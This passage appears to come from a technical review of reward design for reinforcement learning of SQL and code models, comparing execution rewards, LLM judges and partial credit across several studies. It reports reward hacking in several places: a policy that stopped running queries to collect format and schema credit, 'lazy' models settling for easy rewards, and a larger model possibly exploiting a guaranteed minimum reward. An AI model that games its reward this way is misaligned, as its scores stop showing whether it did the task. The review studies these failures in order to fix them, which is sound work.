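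### Judges that receive or gather evidence from execution

If judges grade poorly because they cannot run the code, showing them its output should help. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BigCodeReward, a benchmark of about 4,700 conversations in which a person ran code from two models and voted for one of them or a tie. Fifteen judges predicted each vote twice, once from the code alone and once with the execution output, which could be text, a plot or a screenshot of a web page or game.

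Thirteen of the 15 judges improved. GPT-4o went from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate judge when shown the output, went from 58.7% to 66.2%. The gains were largest for diagrams, where the code's purpose is to produce an image. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 55.0% to 71.8% on these. The other two judges got worse, with InternVL3-78B falling from 57.3% to 46.8% and the smaller InternVL3-38B from 55.9% to 48.0%. Both dropped sharply on web pages, games and creative coding but improved on algorithmic problem solving, where the output is more likely to be text. This suggests they had trouble with the images. Zhuo and colleagues conclude more broadly that some models do not yet handle such mixed input robustly.

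Unlike the accuracy figures for functions and queries, these percentages measure agreement with people's preferences, which include taste in design, rather than with test results. People also disagree with each other, so no judge could score 100%. Even so, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that 13 automated judges fell short of the level of agreement among humans on code completion, code edits and chat-based coding. Execution output may improve judges' scores in BigCodeReward partly because the judge then sees what the voter saw.

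Farrag's experiment, which does use correctness labels, found a much smaller benefit. Software ran each program on the examples in its requirement, and the judge received the expected and actual results. The prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. False rejections fell by 1.5 percentage points and false accepts by 0.5. With the corrected labels, the change in false rejections was too small to distinguish from zero. The judges were already good at short programs, and a program with a subtle bug often passes the examples in its requirement, so the results added little to what the judges could work out by reading.

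Better evidence has a larger effect. Farrag cites a 2026 study in which Guo and colleagues had six models judge larger changes to software. Once they had the official test results, five of the six models rejected fewer acceptable changes, and two of them judged every change correctly. In another study Farrag cites, telling two judges only that all the tests had passed made no significant difference.

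*AJ-Bench* (2026) evaluates judges that use tools to inspect the environment in which another model has worked. Its 155 tasks cover search, graphical interfaces and data systems. Judges with tools did consistently better than ordinary LLM judges, although many of the tasks remained difficult for them. In the shop example, a judge with access to the database could list the distinct values in the status column and find only S, P and X. It would still have to guess what X stands for, but it would have good reason to reject the query that filters on "cancelled".

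## A small model learns SQL: from a judge alone to a live database

A judge's error rate is only an indirect indication of how well a model will learn from its verdicts. In *Teaching a Smol Model to Write SQL Queries* (2026), the developer diicell describes a project that started with a judge as the only reward and ended with a reward based mainly on running queries. The project trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters, to answer questions over four databases covering films, COVID-19, posts on the technology forum Hacker News, and UK property sales. Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, paid for the computing.

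The account's summary of results describes the outcome of the judge-only stage in one word, "unstable". diicell doesn't provide a training curve, name the judge or describe its prompt. "Unstable" may mean that the judge's verdicts were inconsistent, but the database connection was also causing trouble at the time. The policy already had a tool for running queries at this stage, but its reward didn't come from execution.

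### Connecting a database to training

During a rollout, the policy could look up tables and try out queries in the database. Later designs also used query results to compute the reward. Getting this to work took about a week and several failed attempts.

The first choice was ClickHouse, a database that diicell used at work. Its makers run a public playground with example questions, but the playground accepts only 200 requests an hour. One of diicell's later training batches had 256 rollouts, so even at one query per rollout, that batch would have exceeded the hourly limit.

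A local copy of the data removed that limit. The copy was in chDB, a version of ClickHouse that runs inside another program, and the policy reached it through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The connection offered little beyond running queries, and a small model has to guess table and column names without tools for listing them. A full ClickHouse server had better tools and worked on diicell's machine, but on Prime Intellect's infrastructure it refused connections from outside its container. Calling chDB directly from Python avoided the network, but chDB allows only one connection per session, and the training software runs many processes at once.

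DuckDB, another database that runs inside a program, handled multiple connections without these problems. The switch meant rebuilding the four databases and rewriting the questions. DeepSeek V3, a large language model, generated new reference answers. The policy now had four tools, one each to list tables, list columns, show sample rows and run a query.

### Exact matches and partial credit

The first reward on DuckDB was binary. Software compared a hash, a short fingerprint, of the query's result with the hash of the reference result and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward rose to about 0.44 as the policy learned the easy questions, then stopped rising.

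On the harder questions, all 16 rollouts in a group failed, so the policy learned nothing from them. If a policy answers a question correctly once in 100 attempts, all 16 rollouts fail 85% of the time, compared with 3% if it succeeds once in five. Prime Intellect's *Training*, a guide to the software behind diicell's runs, recommends groups of at least eight for this reason and describes 16 to 32 as common.

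The next design gave partial credit. It scored column names by Jaccard similarity, the number of columns the two results share divided by the number that appear in either. It scored rows by F1, which combines the share of returned rows that are correct with the share of correct rows that the query returned. If the reference rows are 1, 2 and 3 and the query returns 1, 2 and 4, the row F1 is 2/3, while the binary reward would be zero.

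The policy now had something to learn from on hard questions, but the average still stalled at between 0.44 and 0.50. These are the approximate rewards that diicell lists for different kinds of answer, along with those of the softer score that came next:

| Answer | Binary | Partial credit | Soft execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, correct format only | 0 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Valid query, wrong result | 0 | 0.467 | 0.250 |
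| Partly correct result | 0 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With partial credit, a policy that wrote valid queries but never got one right could average 0.467, about where training stalled. The 16 rollouts for a question typically scored between 0.42 and 0.52, and diicell concluded that the advantages were mostly noise. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which enlarges small differences whether or not they are meaningful, and a query that scores 0.48 may be no closer to the right answer than one that scores 0.44.

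The soft execution score, which diicell adapted from the composite reward of an earlier project called Reasoning-SQL, reduced the incentive to give wrong answers. A partly correct result now scored 0.40 more than a valid query with a wrong result, up from 0.08. The average reward reached about 0.49.

The soft score's average of 0.49 is not necessarily an improvement on the binary reward's 0.44, because the two use different scales. The binary average is the share of answers that matched exactly. If every answer under the soft score either matched exactly or was a valid query with a wrong result, an average of 0.49 would mean that only 32% matched exactly.

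Another developer, x32, had better results with a binary reward than with partial credit. In *spider-rl-qwen3-4b*, x32 used GiGPO, a relative of GRPO, to train a compressed version of the same kind of model on 300 questions from the Spider benchmark. Removing partial credit raised accuracy on medium-difficulty questions by 9.3 percentage points. According to x32, partial credit had led the model to write valid but mediocre queries. The version x32 recommends matched the reference result on 51.6% of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, up from 44.0% before training, and on 55.5% of 128 test questions, up from 50.0%.

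Ties were still a problem, since the rewards within 87% of x32's groups were identical. On the development set, accuracy rose by about 10 points on easy questions and 12 on medium ones, but fell from 31.0% to 28.7% on hard ones. These results come from one training run per setting, so small differences may be chance. Both projects had problems when valid but wrong queries received too much reward. x32 solved this by giving them no reward, while diicell reduced their reward.

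### Reward without running the query

The composite reward included credit for correct formatting, valid syntax and use of the right tables and columns. After reading the rollouts, diicell found that the policy had stopped calling the tool that runs queries. It wrote plausible SQL and earned about 0.4 from these three parts without risking a failed tool call.

To fix this, diicell multiplied the whole reward by 0.15 whenever the policy had not run a query, which cut 0.4 to 0.06. A small bonus for running queries would have left most of the 0.4 in place. The multiplier also applies to correct answers, so an exactly right query that the policy never ran earns at most 0.15 before bonuses. That is less than the 0.25 for a valid query that the policy ran but that returned the wrong result. The penalty trains the policy to check its queries, but it makes the reward a somewhat less accurate measure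 of correctness.

The average reward was about 0.49 both before and after this change. The exploit was visible only in the rollouts themselves.

Rewarding a model for exploring a database can also make it explore too much. *SQLEnv*, a project that trained the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to query databases, tried a reward for cumulative progress toward the answer, but the policy kept exploring and never answered. In diicell's final formula, exploration earns a flat bonus of 0.08, so looking at more tables doesn't increase the bonus.

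### Reference results that changed between runs

After a run of 200 steps stalled at 0.49, diicell checked the training data and found that 30 to 40 of the roughly 100 reference queries used LIMIT without ORDER BY. LIMIT caps the number of rows that a query returns, and ORDER BY sorts them. Without a sort, SQL doesn't specify which rows come back. On the shop's table from the first section, this query could return orders 1 and 2 on one run and orders 5 and 6 on another:

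```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders LIMIT 2;
```

A correct answer could therefore score 1 at one step and 0 at the next. The first score would make the policy more likely to write that query again, and the second would make it less likely. The policy can't exploit these false rejects because they are random, but they weaken the reward on about a third of the questions. If correct answers to 35 of 100 questions never matched the reference, even a perfect policy would average 0.65 under a binary reward.

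Sorting alone doesn't always solve the problem. If a question asks for the five highest-rated films and two films tie for fifth place, the query may return either one. The rewritten queries therefore had a second sorting rule to break ties. This problem would not have arisen with a text-only judge, since it doesn't compare rows.

The dataset was also too small. A batch of 256 rollouts covered much of it, and the easy questions soon gave no signal because every rollout got them right. diicell then added more medium and hard questions, some aimed at mistakes seen in rollouts, such as counting all rows instead of distinct values. The final set had 578 questions, 491 for training and 87 held out for testing.

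### What raised the average

The largest gain with a clear starting point came from getting the policy to reason between tool calls. diicell ran Claude and DeepSeek models on the same questions and noticed that they did this, for example by noting a column's data type before writing a query, while Qwen3-4B only made the calls. diicell then wrote a new system prompt that told Qwen3-4B to explore the tables, plan, run the query and check the result, and added a second reward multiplier, from 0.4 to 1.0, that depended on how much reasoning the policy wrote between calls. The average reward rose to about 0.62.

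In one rollout from step 20 of a later run with a live database, the question asked for films with their actors and roles. The policy's query used a "name" column that the actors table didn't have, so DuckDB returned an error. The policy then listed the table's columns, found "first_name" and "last_name", rewrote the query and earned a reward of 1.0. This correction depended on the policy receiving the error message during the rollout, since the execution reward came only at the end.

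| Stage | Reported average reward |
|---|---|
| ClickHouse, LLM judge only | "unstable" |
| DuckDB, binary match | about 0.44 |
| Partial credit | about 0.44 |
| Soft execution score | about 0.49 |
| Multiplier for not running a query | about 0.49 |
| New prompt and reasoning multiplier | about 0.62 |
| Repaired and larger dataset, small bonuses | about 0.71 |
| Best of five final runs | 0.848 |

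The move from the judge to execution rewards also changed the database, the tools and the reference answers. There was no DuckDB run with only a judge, so it's unclear from the account how much of the improvement came from the new reward. Most of the later improvement came after the policy had started training on execution results. The final runs used larger batches of 512 rollouts and tried different learning rates and settings for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

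### The final reward and the return of the judge

With its parts renamed for clarity, the final formula is

```
base   = (5·execution + 1·syntax + 0.5·schema + 0.5·format) / 7
reward = min(1, base × run × reasoning + bonuses)
```

Here "run" is 1 if the policy ran a query and 0.15 if it didn't, and "reasoning" lies between 0.4 and 1.0. The policy can earn up to 0.24 in bonuses for exploring the tables, correcting mistakes, recovering from errors and ending with a query. The execution part raises F1 to the power 1.5, so an F1 of 0.5 earns about 0.35, and there is a further bonus when F1 is at least 0.95. With these weights, syntax, schema and format can contribute at most 2/7, or about 0.29, so the 0.4 from the earlier exploit probably came from a version with different weights.

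The formula uses the higher of two F1 scores, one for whole rows and one for individual values. The scores can disagree when a query returns the right values in a different structure. For those cases, diicell brought back an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It runs only when the value score is high and the row score is low, on perhaps 20 to 30% of rollouts. Like the FLEX judge in the previous section, it reviews cases that comparing results can't settle.

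Such cases do need a closer look, because a query can return all the right values in the wrong rows. Suppose the reference result lists 3 orders for Ann and 5 for Ben, but a query returns 5 for Ann and 3 for Ben. If the value score ignores which row a value belongs to, as its name suggests, this result would score perfectly, and the formula would give it full credit for execution. A judge could catch the error, but the published formula has no term for the judge's verdict, so it is unclear how a rejection would lower the reward.

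### What 0.848 measures

The account's introduction says the model learned to "correctly answer 84.8%" of the held-out questions. The results table gives the same figure as 0.848 avg@8, the average score over eight attempts at each question. According to Prime Intellect's *Evaluation*, the company's evaluation tool scores rollouts with the environment's own reward functions, and diicell's environment has only one, the composite reward. The 84.8% is therefore almost certainly an average composite reward, not a share of exactly correct answers.

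The two can differ a lot. A query whose result has an F1 of 0.8, with full marks for everything else, has a base reward of about 0.80. Bonuses for exploring the tables and ending with a query raise it to 0.91, even though the answer is wrong. An exactly right answer with the same two bonuses but no written reasoning gets 0.51. An average reward of 0.848 could mean that 70% of answers were exact and scored 1 while the rest averaged 0.49, or that nearly all were exact and some lost reward for thin reasoning.

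The score is also the best of five final runs, which ended between 0.784 and 0.848 on the same 87 questions. Two of the runs had settings that diicell considered equivalent, and they finished at 0.827 and 0.784. A gap that large between near-identical runs makes it hard to say that the winning settings were better. All 87 questions are about the same four databases as the training set, so the score doesn't show how well the model would do on a database it had never seen.

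## Text-to-SQL training with and without a judge

Execution rewards for text-to-SQL go back to Seq2SQL in 2017, as Weng, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Graph-Reward-SQL*. More recent systems differ in what they add to execution rewards, and one replaces them. Their developers all report good results, but the systems also differ in training data, starting models and prompts, so a better score doesn't by itself show that the reward was better.

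### A judge for failed queries

diicell's composite reward came from Reasoning-SQL, which does use a judge. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, argue that execution alone gives too little feedback, because a nearly right query and a hopeless one both score zero. Their reward adds up six scores, each between 0 and 1 before weighting:

| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
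| Execution | 3 | Whether the result matches the reference result |
| LLM judge | 2 | How close the query is to the reference query |
| Syntax | 1 | Whether the query runs without an error |
| Schema | 1 | Overlap in the tables and columns used |
| N-grams | 1 | Overlap in two-token sequences |
| Format | 1 | Whether the answer follows the required layout |

The judge receives the question, BIRD's hint, the reference query and the generated query, but no query results. Its prompt lists twelve rules, and it must return only a number. Some rules follow from the question, such as not selecting columns the user didn't ask for, while others are closer to style conventions, such as preferring joins to nested queries. According to the paper's method section, the judge grades only queries that fail the execution check.

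In the shop example, the query that filters on 'cancelled' fails that check but still gets 3 points for running, following the format and using the right table and columns. If the n-gram score splits the text at spaces, it adds another 0.78, because seven of the nine distinct two-token sequences in the two queries match. A cruder query, `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`, would score about 2.43 in total. Execution alone would give both queries zero. The extra terms rank the 'cancelled' query higher before the judge scores either one, and in a group with no correct query, training would make the 'cancelled' query more likely.

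The weights prevent any wrong query from outscoring a correct one. A wrong query can earn at most 6 points: 2 from the judge and 1 from each of the four smaller terms. A query with the right result earns at least 6, because it gets 3 for execution and 1 for syntax, and automatically receives the judge's full 2 points. The rule awarding those 2 points automatically appears only in the appendix pseudocode, and it matters for interpreting the results.

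### What "Only RLAIF" means

Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different combinations of these terms and tested it on BIRD's 1,534 development questions. In the main test, Gemini 1.5 Pro first picked out the relevant part of each schema. A second test supplied the correct part, so mistakes in picking it could not affect the score.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Accuracy with the correct schema |
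|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 58.73% | 64.01% |
| Execution only | 62.32% | 68.90% |
| Execution, syntax, schema, n-grams | 63.75% | 69.94% |
| "Only RLAIF" | 63.75% | 69.16% |
| All rewards | 64.01% | 70.66% |

RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is the paper's name for the judge reward. The table therefore seems to show that training with a judge reward, without using a database, beats training with an execution reward by 1.43 points. That would be surprising, because SQL judges accepted many wrong queries in the tests described earlier.

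The paper never defines "Only RLAIF", but the pseudocode suggests a different reading, in which training would still depend on execution. If a query's result matches the reference result, the judge term is 1 and the program doesn't call the judge. Otherwise, the term is the judge's score. Training on this term alone would therefore give full marks automatically to queries whose results match, and use the judge only to give partial credit to the rest.

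Alternatively, the judge may have graded every query in this run. Its prompt would still have included the reference query, which made a large difference to judges' accuracy in the FLEX experiments. Either way, the result doesn't show that a judge with only the question and schema can replace execution.

The differences are also small. A lead of 1.43 points is about 22 questions out of 1,534, and with the correct schema it shrinks to 0.26 points, or four questions. Adding the judge to the other rewards gained four questions in the main test and 11 with the correct schema. The table gives one figure for each reward and doesn't show the spread over repeated runs. Training with all the rewards but without written reasoning gave 62.25%, so removing the reasoning lowered the score about as much as removing every reward except execution.

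### Execution and almost nothing else

By contrast, *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the database company Snowflake and two universities, uses no judge and doesn't compare a query's text with the reference query. A query earns 1 if its result matches the reference result, 0.1 if it runs but returns something else, and 0 if it doesn't run.

Their main reason is reward hacking. A policy can earn points for overlapping text or plausible table names without answering the question, much as diicell's policy received about 0.4 for queries it had never run. A reward based on the final result gives a policy fewer ways to do this.

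The 0.1 can matter more than its size suggests. If a group has four wrong queries that run and four that don't, GRPO's scaling gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if running were worth a full point. Once the group contains a correct query, the 0.1 has much less influence.

Yao and colleagues also report that more finely graded rewards brought no significant improvement and led to "lazy" behavior, in which models settled for easy short-term rewards. The paper gives no figures for those runs, so it's hard to tell how bad the problem was or whether a better-designed partial reward would have avoided it. Raising the number of rollouts per question from 16 to 24 or 32 didn't help much either. Training questions that language models had written as variations on BIRD lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.9% to 62.5%, and filtering those questions only brought accuracy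 back to 64.9%.

Other changes raised accuracy considerably while the reward stayed the same. Training the 32B model online, so that it kept learning from fresh attempts, raised accuracy on BIRD's development set from 64.9% to 66.6%. Starting from OmniSQL-32B, a model already trained on SQL examples, raised it to 67.9%, and adapting OmniSQL's prompt raised it to 70.5%. The prompt alone added 2.6 points, more than the 1.69-point difference between using only the execution reward and using all the rewards in the Reasoning-SQL experiment.

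The 32B model scored 71.83% on BIRD's test set, which put it first among single models on the benchmark's leaderboard in 2025. The 7B version scored 68.9% on the development set, compared with 64.01% for Reasoning-SQL at the same size, but it started from a stronger model. Training added 5.0 points to OmniSQL-7B's initial score of 63.9%, while Reasoning-SQL's training added 5.3 points to its starting model.

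Yao and colleagues tried to make a fairer comparison with Reasoning-SQL by retraining a 14B model on BIRD's training data alone. It scored 66.49%, which is 1.18 points above the 65.31% scored by Pourreza and colleagues' trained 14B model. Yao and colleagues instead compared it with a score of 64.21%, which gives a lead of 2.28 points, but that score belongs to an untrained model that Pourreza and colleagues prompted with examples of Reasoning-SQL's style of reasoning.

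In the same comparison, the simple reward leads by 5.77 points on the Spider benchmark, but differences between the two papers' test procedures seem to shift scores by more than that. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 79.4% on Spider in one paper and 86.6% in the other. The training data was also filtered differently. Snowflake's team removed questions whose reference queries return nothing, because any query that returns nothing would match them, while Reasoning-SQL's team removed questions that two language models had flagged as incorrect. The comparison shows that a simple reward can compete with a complicated one, but it doesn't show that the simple reward caused the lead.

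### Partial credit for results

Like diicell, *Think2SQL* (Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) bases partial credit on the rows that a query returns. It uses three measures: cell precision is the share of returned values that belong in the answer, cell recall is the share of the answer's values that the query returned, and tuple cardinality compares the number of rows returned with the number in the answer. A query that returns the right rows with an extra column might have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

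They trained Qwen3-4B on BIRD with five rewards, keeping the model, data and random seed the same. The sparse reward gives 0.95 for an exact match and 0.05 for correct formatting. The first dense reward replaces the exact match with partial credit. The second, which they call gated, gives nothing to queries that don't run. Queries that run get partial credit, and properly formatted ones get at least 0.1. The other two rewards come from Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1, an earlier system that also rewards syntax, format and length.

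| Reward | BIRD | Weighted average of six test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Sparse | 54.5% | 64.5% |
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's | 56.3% | 67.7% |
| SQL-R1's | 57.0% | 66.9% |
| Dense, with format | 55.8% | 68.5% |
| Gated dense | 59.6% | 68.7% |

The gated reward beat the sparse one by 5.1 points on BIRD and by 4.2 on average over the six test sets. It's less clear which part helped. On BIRD, switching from exact matches to partial credit gained 1.3 points, and adding the gate gained another 3.8. On average, partial credit gained 4.0 points and the gate 0.2. Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's reward has no partial credit for results, yet it closed about three quarters of the average gap between the sparse and gated rewards. Some of the apparent benefit of dense rewards may therefore come from distinguishing queries that run from queries that don't.

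Papicchio and colleagues also compared three ways of scaling advantages. Group scaling, the usual method in GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of rewards within the group. Batch scaling divides by the standard deviation across the whole training batch, and the third method doesn't divide. If one rollout in a group of 16 is correct under a binary reward, the group's standard deviation is 0.24, so group scaling multiplies reward differences by about four. If half of all rollouts in the batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5, so batch scaling multiplies them by two. Group scaling therefore puts more weight on questions where nearly every rollout gets the same score.

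For the 4B model, the best combination was the gated reward with group scaling. For the 8B and 14B models, it was the sparse reward with batch scaling, which gave 58.8% and 61.3% on BIRD. At 14B, the gated reward did worse than both the plain dense reward and the sparse one. The researchers suggest that a larger model can exploit the guaranteed 0.1. A simpler explanation is that larger models already get more questions right, so exact matching gives them a useful signal more often.

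The experiment trained every model with seed 42. The reported margins of error, mostly below one point on BIRD, come from generating answers three times with the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. The best 4B model outscored the best 8B model on BIRD, which is a reason for caution. The experiment also used DAPO without the step that replaces groups of answers with identical rewards. The sparse reward produces the most such groups, so it might have done better with that step.

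### Comparing queries without running them

Graph-Reward-SQL replaces execution with a small trained network that compares each generated query with the reference query. First, a tool called Apache Calcite turns both queries into trees of database operations, such as joins and filters, and simplifies them so that many differences in wording disappear. The trees then become graphs, with links that show how data moves between operations. The network passes information along the links within each graph and between similar parts of the two graphs, then summarizes each graph as a list of numbers, h. The score depends on the distance between the two summaries:

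```
M = −‖h_generated − h_reference‖
reward = max(0, 1 + M)
```

Identical summaries score 1, and summaries at least one unit apart score 0. A syntax error scores −1, and a query that Calcite can't turn into a tree scores −0.6.

In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for singers aged 34 or older, but the generated query uses `age > 34` instead of `age >= 34`. No singer in the table is exactly 34, so both queries return the same rows and execution accepts the wrong one. The network can detect the difference because the queries' graphs contain different comparison signs. It could also detect the shop's wrong filter, because the reference contains 'X'. But it might wrongly reject `status IN ('S', 'P')`, which is equivalent to the reference only if the table has no other codes.

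Weng and colleagues trained the network on about 21,000 pairs of queries labeled as equivalent or not. They also trained a conventional reward model, based on the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, to prefer correct queries to wrong ones. They measured each grader's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores an equivalent pair above a non-equivalent one.

| Grader | AUC, Spider | AUC, BIRD | Time per query | GPU memory |
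|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 96.4% | 92.7% | 1.088 s | none |
| Trained reward model | 89.2% | 84.8% | 0.095 s | 9,304 MB |
| Graph network | 97.6% | 94.1% | 0.023 s | 83 MB |

Execution took about 47 times as long as the graph network. Running queries in parallel would narrow the gap, but the researchers still found execution slower in practice.

They then trained policies with each grader and tested them more strictly than usual by running each Spider query on many altered copies of its database. They had only the original databases for BIRD, and the BIRD scores are low because they left out the hints.

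| Policy | Execution reward, Spider / BIRD | Trained reward model, Spider / BIRD | Graph network, Spider / BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 65.3% / 17.2% | 61.4% / 14.2% | 67.7% / 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 71.7% / 26.7% | 68.0% / 22.2% | 72.4% / 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, GRPO | 76.4% / 28.5% | not tested | 78.5% / 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, GRPO | 77.6% / 33.9% | not tested | 78.3% / 34.4% |

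The trained reward model was clearly the worst of the three. With the 6.7B policy, it left the average slightly lower than before reinforcement learning. The graph network beat the execution reward on Spider at every policy size, but on BIRD only with the two larger policies. Its training pairs came from Spider, and Weng and colleagues think it scores BIRD's more complex queries less accurately.

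The graph network grades queries quickly and doesn't need a database during training, but someone must write a correct reference query for every training question. Execution rewards need a database, but they can use just the correct answer instead of a reference query, as they did when Kulkarni and Srikumar trained SQLCoder-7B.

### Which differences survive

Training with execution rewards improved almost every model in these studies. An exception is CodeGemma-7B, which Kulkarni and Srikumar trained with the same reward that had raised SQLCoder-7B's accuracy by 18 points. CodeGemma made fewer syntax errors but didn't get more answers exactly right. Since the same reward can affect two 7B models so differently, a difference of one or two points between systems with different starting models is weak evidence about their rewards.

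The random seed can also change which reward does better. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) trained a 3.35B model with two execution rewards, using three seeds for each. One reward checked a single database, while the other checked several and gave credit for the share on which the results matched. The single-database reward led by 11.7% to 8.4% on questions like those in training, and the multi-database reward led by 1.6 points on Spider, but one of the three seeds reversed both differences. Most of the gaps between rewards in the other studies are no larger and come from single runs.

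The most careful test of partial credit is in mathematics. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a 1.5B model trained with 14 seeds per setting performed equally well, to within three percentage points, with and without a low-weight dense reward. A high weight measurably hurt performance. Across 43 dense-reward runs of a 7B model, no setting beat the plain outcome reward on average. SQL could be different because an almost correct table contains more information than an almost correct number, but none of the studies here repeated a SQL comparison that many times.

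Other SQL experiments give mixed results. *SQL-ASTRA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 5% gain on BIRD over GRPO with a binary reward. Its method gives partial credit by comparing the set of values in each column, but caps that credit because the right values can appear in the wrong rows. It also outperformed Arctic-Text2SQL-R1's 7B system using identical models. But the method also scores every turn of a longer interaction with the database, so partial credit may not explain the whole gain.

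*ACE-SQL* (2026) tested both kinds of reward on a model that selects columns for another model. A reward for exactly the right set improved selection by 2.7 points, while partial credit improved it by only 0.8. Partial credit also lowered the whole system's accuracy to 1.5 points below its starting level, perhaps because it favored reasonable but incomplete selections.

Rewarding intermediate steps seems safer when the reward depends on the final result. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) compared ways of rewarding a policy for finding the right tables and columns. The default version gives this reward only if the final query returns the right result. Giving it even when the final query was wrong led to the lowest accuracy of the versions tested, 52.7%, and the policy spent more turns exploring. *DualSQL* (2026) has a similar rule for SQL generation. A correct query receives a reward of 1 plus a small bonus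 for using tools, and a wrong one receives neither.

The evidence favors partial credit for small models that rarely get a query exactly right, provided that the credit comes from query results and a correct answer is still worth much more. It's doubtful that partial credit helps larger models. The benefit of a judge is even less certain, since the main evidence is the four to 11 extra questions in Pourreza and colleagues' experiment.

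### More knowledge or fewer ties

A judge could improve an execution reward by correcting execution's mistakes or by breaking ties between queries that all failed. Reasoning-SQL's judge has little opportunity to correct mistakes. It scores only queries that execution rejected, so it can't catch a wrong query that matched the reference result by luck. It can partly correct a false reject by giving a good score to a correct query whose result differs from the reference.

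An execution reward also can't discourage needlessly complicated queries that return the right rows. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Blindness* that training doesn't systematically reduce an error if queries with and without it get the same average reward. In their simulation, which involved no language model, joins that never changed the result stayed at 20% of queries after 2,000 steps of training on execution, while filter errors fell from 30% to 0.4%. A judge could penalize these joins if it scored queries that pass execution, but Reasoning-SQL gives those queries full marks without running its judge.

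The judge therefore more likely helps by breaking ties. Simple comparisons of text and schema also break ties, and adding them to the execution reward brought accuracy to 63.75%, the same as "Only RLAIF". Adding the judge as well made little difference.

Results from Graph-Reward-SQL also support this explanation. Training the 1.3B model with execution reward alone gave an average of 41.25% over Spider and BIRD. Weng and colleagues raised this to 43.53% by adding a simple rule that gives credit for matching parts of the operation tree, although the rule alone gave only 38.77%. Adding a graph network to execution instead gave 42.38%, even though the network is much more accurate than the rule. They suggest that execution and the graph network both judge the whole query, so the network adds less to execution than a score for the query's parts does. Some tie-breakers make the policy worse, however.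 Adding credit for matching syntax trees, which penalizes equivalent queries written differently, lowered the average to 39.41%.

Group size may explain part of the disagreement between Reasoning-SQL, which generates six queries per question, and Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, which generates 16. If the policy succeeds one time in ten, all six queries fail 53% of the time, while all 16 fail only 19% of the time. Reasoning-SQL should therefore gain more from partial credit, which can distinguish between queries when they all fail.

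A judge is more likely to contribute knowledge when the automatic check rejects correct answers for superficial reasons. *Reasoning-Table* (2025) trained models to answer questions about tables and compared string matching with a judge that had the reference answer and could recognize the same date in two formats. Training with the judge improved accuracy on WikiTQ, a dataset where many questions have several valid answers, but had little effect elsewhere. diicell's judge has a similar role because it reviews only results with the right values in an unexpected structure.

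None of these studies directly tested whether a judge does more than break ties. A direct test would train with execution plus a judge, execution plus a tie-breaker that takes little compute, and execution plus judge scores shuffled among the failed queries, with several seeds for each. If the real judge scores did no better than the simpler tie-breaker, the judge would be using more compute than necessary to break ties.

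### Where execution-trained systems stand

The version of the Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 paper that Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) published in July no longer claims first place on BIRD and instead describes the model as among the leading entries. In August 2026, Thinking Machines reported in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that ReViSQL-K2.6, another model trained by reinforcement learning, had passed the human score of 92.96%. BIRD lists that score for data engineers and database students on its own test set, whereas Thinking Machines tested the model on a different set of questions that experts had checked. ReViSQL-K2.6 generates 16 queries, groups them by their execution results and picks one from the largest group, at a cost of $0.56 per question. It was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 12 to 15% of their cost.

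## The same model trained by tests and by a judge

Fetanat started every training run from the same open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which avoids the differences in starting model that complicate the text-to-SQL results. Fetanat compared five reward designs, using GRPO on mathematics and Python code. Two designs used LLM judges, a strong one (Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct) and a weak one (the same 7B model that the policy started from). The other three used automatic checks, including exact matching with a reference answer and execution tests. Fetanat then used all five methods to score the same saved answers.

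The judges' prompt contains the problem, a reference solution and the model's full response. It instructs the judges to output a single character, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, without any reasoning. These judges have more information than a judge that sees only a question and an answer, but they can't work through the code before they reply.

The main measure is Pass@32, the share of problems on which a scorer accepts at least one of 32 answers. A companion study, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), later repeated the code evaluation and found that most of the trained models' answers were no longer valid Python.

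### Agreement on mathematics

On mathematics, training raised Pass@32 by 28 to 33 points under all five scorers. For any one trained model, the measured gain differed by at most 1.1 points between scorers, so the choice of scorer had little effect. It can matter more in other settings. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) scored saved answers from Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained by reinforcement learning on multiple-choice science questions. The measured gain was 30.6 points when the scoring program looked for the answer only inside a LaTeX box, but 9.8 points when it also read answers in the surrounding text, because training had mostly taught the model to use the box. This effect almost disappeared on two standard mathematics benchmarks, where the models boxed nearly all their answers before and after training.

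The choice of reward made little visible difference either. Measured by exact matching, the model trained on the strong judge's verdicts and the one trained on the weak judge's both gained 32.9 points. Three models trained on exact matching with different random seeds gained 33.0, 29.3 and 29.0 points, so both judge-trained models fall within that range.

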